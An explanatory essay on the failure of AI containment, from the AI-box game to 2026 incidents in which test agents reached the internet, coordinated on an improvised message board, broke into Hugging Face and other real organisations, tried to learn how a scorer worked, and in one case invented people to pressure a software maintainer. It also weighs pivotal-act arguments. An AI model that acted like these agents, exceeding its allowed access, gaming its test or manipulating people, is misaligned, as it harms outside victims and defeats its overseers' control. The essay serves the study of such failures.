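# Opposite conclusions drawn from the failure of AI containment

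## What AI containment meant and how it failed

AI containment, often called boxing, means isolating an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators control. The idea predates any system that needed isolating. In its simplest version, developers would run a potentially dangerous system on sealed hardware, talk to it through a text terminal, and release it only once they were satisfied that it was safe. For years, many people who debated advanced AI assumed that developers would do roughly this.

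From the early 2020s, AI companies connected their systems to the web, to other companies' software and to tools for running code. They then began selling these systems as agents, which pursue a task over many steps by taking actions on a computer. Developers still isolated AI systems, but mostly in sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments for running or testing them. Some sandboxes failed in 2026. The best-documented case came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download.

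People who take this history seriously disagree about what to do next, and some of them have arrived at opposite answers.

### The box and its gatekeeper

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of machines more intelligent than people, presented the boxing proposal and his objection to it as a short dialogue. The first speaker suggests sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers, who would keep the system inside until they were convinced it was safe. The second speaker grants that this might hold a system less intelligent than a human, but thinks a more intelligent one would persuade someone to open the box, because securing the hardware does not secure the person at the terminal. The first speaker cannot imagine this happening, since he thinks a person could always answer no, whatever the machine typed.

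Yudkowsky turned the disagreement into a game. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can resolve in advance never to give in, and can resist by argument, stubbornness or dropping out of character, but has to keep talking. The AI player cannot offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum. Neither player may reveal what they said, because Yudkowsky thought readers of a transcript would tell themselves that they would not have fallen for that particular argument.

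He played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20. He wrote most of the rules down only after the second game, though he says he had followed the AI player's rules in both. *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page on the history of the game, counts five games and says the AI player won three. Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one of their games.

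This evidence is thin, and Yudkowsky called it strictly anecdotal. Nobody outside the games can check what happened in them, and he agreed to play only against people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. The results do count against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to say no will always manage it. The gatekeeper's two wins do little to support that claim, because a real gatekeeper would have to win every time, against something better at persuasion than Yudkowsky.

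Yudkowsky's later case against boxing relies less on persuasion. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, begins by noting that an AI is easy to contain if you want nothing from it. You could bury the computers in concrete. But people build such a system to get things that no human could produce, such as new medicines or machines. Suppose the system may speak only to one person, Alice, who is to bring its inventions into being. She will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, and in doing so she will act as the system's arms and legs. On this argument, any channel wide enough to make the system useful is also wide enough for it to do harm.

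The argument is strongest for outputs that nobody can check, such as a design for a new organism. It is weaker for mathematical proofs, because a simple separate program can verify each step, which gives the operators something of value without requiring them to trust the system that wrote it. Some narrow channels may therefore be both useful and fairly safe. But the argument does establish that the most valuable uses, which motivate building the system in the first place, are also the hardest to contain.

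Containment restricts what an AI can do, whatever its aims. Yudkowsky and Soares think one alternative, alignment, could work in principle. An aligned AI reliably does what its developers or humanity would want, even when nothing stops it from doing otherwise.

### Connection by choice

Yudkowsky and Soares say that around 2010, sceptics used to tell them nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. But by 2015, some researchers were arguing that the owners of a boxed system would be constantly tempted to release it, because a system that acts for itself earns more than one that waits for a human to act on its advice.

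The incentive to connect AI to the outside world proved strong, and developers acted on it while their systems were still far weaker than the ones people had imagined containing. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to search the web and cite the pages it used. Microsoft added a chatbot with live search results to Bing in February 2023. A month later OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the chatbot use other companies' services to look up flights or order groceries. The plugins also included a web browser and a tool that ran programs the model had written. That same month an independent programmer published Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's newest model in a loop so that it set itself one subtask after another without waiting for a person.

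AI companies then released agents as commercial products. In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that let its Claude models operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. A month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. In July 2025 OpenAI combined browsing, code execution and access to users' accounts in a single ChatGPT agent.

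Companies took each of these steps openly and deliberately, as product launches. Yudkowsky and Soares say companies did this because an assistant that can read your email and use the web is worth more than one that cannot, and because a company that kept its system tightly confined would lose ground to one that did not. They also point out that such products generate far more activity than people could monitor.

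This counts less against the old expectation than it may seem to, at least for the first few years. The boxing proposal concerned systems that might be dangerous, and a chatbot that looked up flights in 2023 was not one. A developer could connect it and still sincerely intend to isolate a later, more capable model. But there was never a clear point at which to stop, because each model was only somewhat more capable than the one before. By the time much more capable models arrived, customers and staff had come to rely on connected systems.

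Developers did isolate, or try to isolate, some of their training and testing, especially tests of hacking ability. To find out how dangerous a model could be if misused, a developer removes some of its safeguards and instructs it to break into a target. As a precaution, the target is usually a dummy system on a closed network.

### The breaches of 2026

One such test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task asks a model to attack a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it on several models in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended the agents to have no access to the internet and, in most settings, no contact with one another.

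Both had already broken down in training. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal software service, which became an improvised message board over the following weeks. By May 26 an agent had reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people in charge of security incidents did not learn what these signs meant. In early July heavy agent traffic knocked the shared service offline. Security staff fixed the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board, and the company resumed its tests. By July 8 the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the company's technical report as a record of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act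 on.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from three researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between July 8 and July 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had made public.

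The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had been given tasks that nobody could solve as set, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board belonged to a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents worked out a way to produce the flags without doing the hacking, but saw a risk that the automated scorer would check their method and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, and Hugging Face also believed they were looking for the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the flags were obtained, so the effort gained the agents nothing. Some agents continued even after writing in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised.

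Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had run the intrusion from start to finish, and that the company had used its own AI to detect and analyse it. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, quotes the company's later technical account, in which it reconstructs about 17,600 actions and says that the only customer content the agents read was a set of solutions to hacking tests.

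OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, six days after the period that Wijk and colleagues studied ended. By then, agents had also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected its test with the break-in only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

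The METR and Redwood figures deserve more trust than most numbers in this field, but OpenAI chose the dates and questions in scope and could remove non-public information. The transcripts were very long, and the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were. Their account of the agents' motives is less reliable than their count of participants because it relies on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, a problem Anthropic would soon encounter, while the count is based on the messages themselves.

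OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. In six of them, which made up three incidents, Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. Here too the developer had intended a closed network, and Claude had been told that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment.

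In the most serious of the three incidents, as Anthropic judged them in July, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and was installed by 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, identified the target as real, and stopped. Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest run was in April, and Anthropic found the incidents on July 24, the day after it started looking. Neither of the two victims it had managed to contact by the end of July had detected the intrusion.

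On September 9, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs. The company had missed it in its first search because it overlooked a batch of runs that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further case as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying that Claude had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript, changing the evidence it saw each time. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully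 change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model that had originally stopped on its own kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, as well as to the open connection. This matters to anyone who hopes to rely on alignment when containment fails, because both failed in these runs.

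The third disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, which was there to protect AISI's other systems, though people often list the incident with the other two as an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

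AISI had not expected agents to act against outsiders. It ran seven models through 122 attempts at two simulated networks, and in 10 of those runs it found 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the tests, though it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

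On July 28, three days after the activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut everything down within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, since nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself. AISI says that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models and that it did not revisit that judgment fast enough as models improved. The same drift took place in commercial products, but in this case it happened at an institution whose job is to guard against it.

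Only the OpenAI case was a breach in the full sense, because the agents defeated barriers that were in place. Anthropic wrongly believed it had a barrier in place, and in AISI's case there was no barrier to the internet. Outside security specialists quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* attributed the OpenAI and Anthropic cases to preventable human mistakes. Whether better work would have contained these models is a separate and harder question. The three disclosures probably don't cover every incident. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

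In 2002, Yudkowsky and his opponents argued over whether a machine could talk its way past a wary person at a terminal. They assumed that someone would be there to stop it, and that assumption failed in July 2026, when no one was at the terminal. The only person an agent worked hard to persuade was a volunteer software maintainer who had never heard of the test, and who refused. One refusal, to a mid-2026 model, does not settle what a far more capable system could persuade people to do.

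OpenAI also concluded that many models from other developers, including open-weight models, would soon have comparable abilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware, and the original developer can't see what the model does or switch it off. The spread of a capability from the first developer to others is called diffusion. It can help defenders as well as attackers. For example, Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to decode much of what the intruding agents had done. Diffusion also means that a well-guarded sandbox at one company does not contain a similar model running elsewhere.

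The organisations involved responded mainly by tightening containment. OpenAI says it is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, monitoring more closely and setting stricter alignment requirements. AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Some critics are not satisfied with this, and two of the alternatives proposed are opposites. One is that outside limits on AI will keep failing, so only an aligned AI can secure safety, perhaps through a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The other is that controls on AI are futile, so governments and companies should stop attempting them and work on defence instead.

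Both answers predate the events of 2026. In 2002, two decades before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky argued that boxes would not contain an AI, and by 2022 he was writing about the need for a pivotal act. Opponents of limits on open-weight models called those limits unworkable in the policy debates of 2023, before the agents that later broke into Hugging Face existed.

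## The argument that safety needs a decisive act by an aligned AI

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Most of the list explains why alignment is hard, but points 4 to 7 are about how powerful an aligned system would have to be to do much good.

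Put as numbered premises, his reasoning goes like this:

1. Once the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others soon can too, because the chips are everywhere and people keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Yudkowsky's figure is five more actors within two years, with weaker and weaker ones after that.
2. If every powerful actor held back, they would only delay the moment when a weaker one could do it. To remove the deadline, the whole world would have to stop progress in both computer hardware and software.
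3. Sooner or later one of these actors will build such an AI without aligning it, and it will kill everyone.
4. A developer who builds only AI too weak to be dangerous does not prevent this, because AI that weak cannot stop anybody else.
5. So someone has to stop the others with an AI strong enough to be dangerous, and has to do it while only one or a few actors have such an AI.
6. An AI that strong will itself kill everyone unless its developers have aligned it.

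If all of this is right, survival depends on an aligned AI performing a pivotal act. The rest of the list provides most of the support for the claims that an unaligned AI this strong would kill everyone and that somebody would build one.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone was on course to meet this requirement, even though he did not set an especially high standard for alignment. He would accept an AI that carried out the decisive act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

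The two years and the five actors are rough figures with no calculation behind them. The argument would still hold with quite different figures, as long as the leader's head start is short compared with the time needed to negotiate and enforce a global agreement.

The argument depends more on the claim that no weak AI could stop every rival project. Yudkowsky argues that if people could stop them all by means they already understand, they could do it today, without waiting for better AI. They can't, because the rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would stop them. Those people would therefore need an AI that can work out things they cannot, and Yudkowsky thinks no AI that capable is weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. He also doubts that developers could make an AI brilliant at one task and harmless at everything else, since whatever lets a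 system drive red cars also lets it drive blue ones.

This leaves out a middle case. What people can do today depends on their tools and their politics, and both change. A fairly modest AI might make it easy to detect large training runs, for example, or to check that a country was keeping to a treaty, which could let governments do something they cannot do now. Yudkowsky would probably answer that governments would still have to want to do it. If so, the dilemma depends less on the power of AI than it first appears to, and more on pessimism about governments.

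### What "burn all GPUs" was for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most advanced AI. He offered it to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take, rather than as a plan.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would not actually want to use a powerful AI to destroy every GPU. Tiny machines would have to find the GPUs in the open environment and destroy them without hurting anyone, and getting an AI to manage that safely would be needlessly difficult. He calls the example a mild overestimate of what the real task would demand. He says every pivotal act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can discuss respectably, so he chose an example he could disown if someone took offence.

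He tests proposed alignment methods by asking how they would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals fail immediately, either because the system they describe could not do anything that large or because the method would not work on a system that could. On this argument, a technique that keeps a chatbot polite might be useful, but it does not affect whether anyone survives.

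Readers of *AGI Ruin* objected that ordinary processors can do much of the work that GPUs do, and that chip designers could study what the GPU-destroying machines were looking for and disguise new chips. Yudkowsky replied that anyone able to make the first move would also be able to make the next ones. He said the act that would count was melting the GPU farms and then preventing anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development indefinitely.

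The slogan about burning the world's GPUs suggests a single event, but this reply extends the requirement to preventing anyone from ever networking two of them, which means policing computing everywhere for as long as the danger lasts. Yudkowsky said in the same exchange that he could see an easier pivotal act, but he did not describe it, so nobody can tell how mild an overestimate the measure is.

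### What failed containment adds

The decision to connect AI systems and the breaches of 2026 are relevant to fewer parts of the decisive-act argument than one might expect.

Yudkowsky claims that restraint would only buy time, even if every powerful actor practised it. But a delay of several decades would be very valuable, and might be long enough to solve alignment. The argument for a decisive act is therefore much stronger if people will not manage even temporary restraint. The steady run of product launches from 2021 onwards is fair evidence that companies won't manage it unprompted.

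Companies connected their systems when doing so made money and little stood in the way, so their behavior is weaker evidence about what they would do under a law. The July breach is also an awkward example of failed restraint, because OpenAI wanted to contain its models but built the barrier badly. Its decision to resume testing after several warning signs looks more like a failure of will.

The decisive-act argument offers hope only to those who also believe that developers can align a very powerful AI in time and that the pivotal act would then succeed. The history of containment supports neither belief. The evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against the first, since models from both Anthropic and OpenAI kept attacking despite signs that they should stop. These models were far less reliable than a pivotal act would require, although nobody had trained them for such a task.

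In the July incident, AI agents broke into another AI company, which is one way people imagine a pivotal act being carried out. Hugging Face's public models remained intact, but the agents were not trying to destroy anything, so this is weak evidence about what a deliberate attack by a stronger system could achieve. The incident does illustrate how far breaking into a company is from shutting it down, let alone shutting down every AI company.

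Another difficulty is who would carry out the act. Yudkowsky stresses that the first serious attempt has to work, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. OpenAI's first repair of its test environment failed, but the company got another chance. The more careless developers seem, the less reason there is to expect restraint from them or to trust one of them with a pivotal act. Yudkowsky can accept both points because he expected failure, but they are harder to accept for anyone who treats the pivotal act as a solution.

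Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act is needed because AI will spread to many actors, not because containment fails. Even if every careful developer kept its most powerful AI in a box that nothing could escape, a careless developer could still build and release its own. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares a merely safe system to a sponge, which is harmless but does nothing to stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

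The other main participants in the debate over pivotal acts were also writing in 2022, before or just after ChatGPT appeared, and they too based their arguments on rival projects and the behaviour of governments. Arguing directly from the breaches of 2026 to the need for a decisive act skips most of the premises. The breaches make it more plausible that an AI could get out of its developer's control, but they do not establish that weak AI is useless for stopping others or that governments will not act.

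### Whether outsiders would help

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, made the most direct attack on the inference. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) responds to a version of the argument that he had heard from dozens of people, some joking and at least a dozen serious. In this version, AGI is dangerous, and if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

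Critch accepted the premises with one amendment. He wrote that the world, rather than the first group, would be allowing other projects to continue. This brings in everyone the argument had left out. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The company does not have to make every judgment and do all the work alone, by force, at the last minute.

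John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, wrote a much-cited reply. He asked how a company's demonstration would lead the world's governments to act together to prevent dangerous AI when they had not even banned gain-of-function research. In this research, scientists alter viruses and other disease agents in ways that make them more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, often in the hope of preparing for natural outbreaks. Wentworth thought it was the easier case, partly because there is no giant economic incentive to do it. Yudkowsky issued much the same challenge, telling people who put their hopes in regulation to get gain-of-function research banned. He said they would either gain useful experience for the harder problem or at least lose their optimism sooner.

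In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalls giving similar advice since early 2021, when he began telling people who wanted to influence AI policy to treat biological risk as a practice run. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, which he thought should have been enough warning for any government. The interests defending gain-of-function research amounted, as he put it, to half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool and might be helpful. Yet by October 2022, despite what he considered a valiant effort, reformers had achieved approximately nothing. AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

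Soares considered two replies. The first is that AI may go well with only small and imprecise government interventions, a view he said he did not really understand. The second is that governments may listen to senior advisers, and the people giving good advice on pandemics were too new to the field to count as senior. He had some sympathy for the second reply, but asked why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

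Commenters on his essay objected that he was concluding a lot from one case. They pointed to other cases, including the slow spread of nuclear weapons, the destruction of most chemical weapons stocks and the phaseout of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The nuclear case seems the most relevant, since many states had strong reasons to want the bomb. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep it from other states, and had enough leverage over smaller ones to do so. One commenter recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had studied such bans and concluded that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. If that is right, most of these successes give little reason for optimism about AI.

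A better counterexample is the US government's decision in October 2022, the same month as Soares's essay, to begin denying China the chips used to train advanced AI. This was a costly and disruptive step with no equivalent in its treatment of virus research, so governments can evidently take AI more seriously than they take gain-of-function experiments. But the purpose was to hold back a rival, and a government might do that while speeding up its own AI development.

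### What governments did about gain-of-function research

Since 2022 the United States has moved further than Soares's account suggested it would, though slowly and only part of the way.

A new federal oversight policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the White House issued an executive order to replace it one day earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and called for guidance on ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, suspended projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous.

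The science office then missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy as a government contractor, told the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. Supporters of a ban began to worry that no meaningful restrictions would come. At that point the episode fitted Soares's pessimism well, because even an administration that had publicly promised to act seemed unable to follow through.

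On July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, the White House approved a policy on high-risk life sciences research. A summary by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes it as a prohibition on federal funding for research that poses the highest risks to society without matching benefits. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the ban covers work on an agent or toxin that could do significant harm to society, if the work seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent spread more easily, changing which species it can infect, weakening the effect of vaccines and recreating an extinct pathogen. Researchers and their institutions must attest that a project falls outside the ban, and a single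 independent board reviews doubtful cases for all federal agencies.

The policy has a large gap because it applies only to federally supported work, as CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. CIDRAP says that a working group is to explore what to do about privately funded research, and that the policy was planned to be put into practice in mid-November 2026. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's categories were so broad that it would make the country less able to deal with outbreaks. So even this supposedly easy case has serious opponents, contrary to the impression Soares gave.

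Wentworth's question assumed a world that does not ban gain-of-function research, and that assumption is now partly out of date. The US funding rule shows that a government can stop funding a dangerous line of research despite objections from scientists. But Wentworth and Soares were asking for worldwide coordination, which a rule in one country does not supply. The United States also took more than six years from the start of the pandemic to adopt the rule, much longer than the roughly two years Yudkowsky allowed between the first dangerous AI and several more.

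A failure to ban gain-of-function research would also be stronger evidence about AI than a success. Governments that cannot ban something few people want will probably fail to ban something many people want very much, but success in the easier case does not imply success in the harder one. The 2026 policy therefore removes some of the support that the decisive-act argument drew from gain-of-function research, but does little to show that Critch's outsiders would help.

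### The cost of intending it

Critch's other objections do not depend on how governments behave. He asks what would happen to an organisation that spent years preparing to shut down everyone else's AI projects, whether by hacking, physical sabotage, mass media campaigns or threats.

Such an organisation would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If it ever obtained a powerful technology, it would be under pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. Critch later added that an executive would have reason to fear such employees, because a developer who is willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good may also take the AI on a thumb drive and deploy it against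 the executive's own company.

Rivals would find out as well, if only because staff change jobs. They would then have reason to speed up, both to keep some control over the future by reaching AGI first and for fear that an attack on their hardware might go wrong and kill them. So the intention to perform a pivotal act could make the race more dangerous for years before anyone was able to perform one, even if nobody ever did.

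Critch thinks humanity should develop the means to shut down hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI had escaped onto the internet or a country was building one unsafely. He objects to AI developers giving themselves this job. They would be acting on their own authority, with an AI that might be deceiving them, against people who had never agreed to it.

Wentworth answered that the drawbacks of a pivotal act have to be compared with those of regulation, which may never happen. If outside help is very unlikely to arrive, a plan with serious drawbacks and a small chance of working could still be the better choice. Critch replied that Wentworth was still considering only the act itself and leaving out the harm that intending to carry it out does along the way.

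These replies are compatible. A fair comparison would weigh the racing and fear against the likely failure of governments, but neither man attached probabilities to these things, and there was little evidence to base them on. Critch's point does change the comparison, because it means a pivotal act does more harm than regulation when it fails. A failed attempt at regulation mostly leaves the world where it was, perhaps with less time, while a failed attempt at a pivotal act leaves competitors more frightened and hurried, and the organisation behind it may cause a catastrophe while trying to prevent one. So even if a pivotal act is the only plan that could work, its chance of working has to outweigh the harm it does when it fails.

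The extent of this harm depends on whether anyone important intends to carry out a decisive act. In 2022 Critch wrote, with relief, that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to. That limits the harm, but it also leaves no obvious candidate to carry out the act the argument calls for.

### Surviving the response

A commenter on Critch's essay pointed out that a developer who aligned its AI and destroyed its rivals' hardware would then face every government on Earth. A reader of *AGI Ruin* raised a similar problem with Yudkowsky, predicting that unless a major government backed the team, the nearest authority would arrest its members, seize the AI and put it to other uses.

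Yudkowsky conceded that he did not see how the world could realistically end up with a team able to carry out a pivotal act, even if the alignment problem were solved. He could not picture the current owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments, knowingly going along with one. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, setting up a secret team or making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He still thought this was much easier to imagine than a solution to alignment.

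The reader doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger powers would be tempted to seize the AI, and a small state that had just helped destroy a lot of other people's property would face tremendous pressure. Yudkowsky replied that machines capable of finding and melting every GPU farm could probably melt other things too, so threatening a country with such an ally would be much less attractive.

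This may well be true, but it would mean having an AI that can hold off every army in the world, rather than one that performs a single large task and stops. The developer would need to keep that ability for as long as governments objected. Whoever controlled such a system could rule if they chose to, so other people's safety would depend on its owners' intentions as well as its alignment. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a more powerful system operating in a more dangerous setting is also harder to align. If the act has to include surviving governments' response, "burn all GPUs" may not overestimate the power required.

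### A pivot without a single actor

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, written after *AGI Ruin* came out, Critch (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that no act can be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else. But he concludes that many actors should change the world's direction together, because it is so dangerous for any one actor to do it alone.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a network of devices could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running an out-of-control AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it under their own laws. He does not claim that the process would succeed, but he thinks it would be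 safer, because the change would come piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would alarm others by planning to transform the world alone.

Yudkowsky responded scathingly, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that the honest answer involved something like a world dictatorship. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a proposal can sound less scary just because it is vague.

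One reader, who seemed to know computer security well, argued that engineers can build systems that are effectively impossible to hack if they run fixed code on special hardware and accept very little input. Another answered that a detector of dangerous AI could hardly meet those conditions, because it would have to take in large amounts of data from untrusted machines and receive regular updates, which would give a clever AI many ways to attack it. Someone also asked what the network would do if it was in the United States and the suspect computer was in China or Russia.

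These are good objections to the immune system, but Critch had offered it only as an illustration and had explicitly set aside whether it would be enough. They are weaker against his general point that an outcome reached by many consenting parties would be safer than one imposed by a single laboratory. That point would be much stronger if somebody could describe a process that would work, which Critch had not done. Yudkowsky had not described a workable pivotal act either, so he could not press this criticism very far.

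Their disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because a pivotal act does not have to be unilateral. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an introductory explainer, notes that people now typically use the term for a unilateral action taken with powerful AI. Yudkowsky originally defined it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, which doesn't require a lone actor, force, or AI.

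*AGI Ruin* says that restraint merely delays the deadline unless the whole world halts progress in computer hardware and software, an exception Yudkowsky considered too remote to plan around. Others in the debate have taken it more seriously, pointing out that GPUs have to be manufactured, so a moratorium could in principle last as long as needed. Sceptics reply that governments would struggle to agree on one, or to enforce it for long enough with the means they have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, later came out in favour of a treaty. If governments enforced a worldwide halt until someone solved alignment, that would itself be a pivotal act, carried out without an aligned AI.

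## The argument that developers should build aligned AI first

Some developers of advanced AI agree with Yudkowsky that nobody will hold it back for long, but they draw a much milder conclusion. They argue that if AI is coming anyway, it matters a lot who builds it. A careful developer is more likely than a careless one to end up with an aligned system, so careful developers should take the lead. They need to build well and early, but they don't need to perform a pivotal act or interfere with anyone else's hardware.

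### From Altman's email to Amodei's essay

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the text.

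The email goes straight from "it will happen" to "someone else should do it first" without explaining why someone else would do it more safely. Altman did expect some limits, and he and Musk were also planning a public letter on regulation. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman proposed in June that they hold the letter back until the new lab was under way. He could then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety, and Musk agreed.

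Anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leader can use this reasoning. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Whatever part the argument played in those decisions, several more companies were now racing in a field that began with a worry about Google.

Amodei stated the inevitability premise most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for building AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company held back, he argued, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop when AI is so valuable and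 there is no way to enforce an agreement.

He did think what he called a slight moderation was possible. Democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines for making them, which would set the autocracies back a few years. Democracies could then use some of that lead to build more carefully. He added that US policymakers had largely rejected even this.

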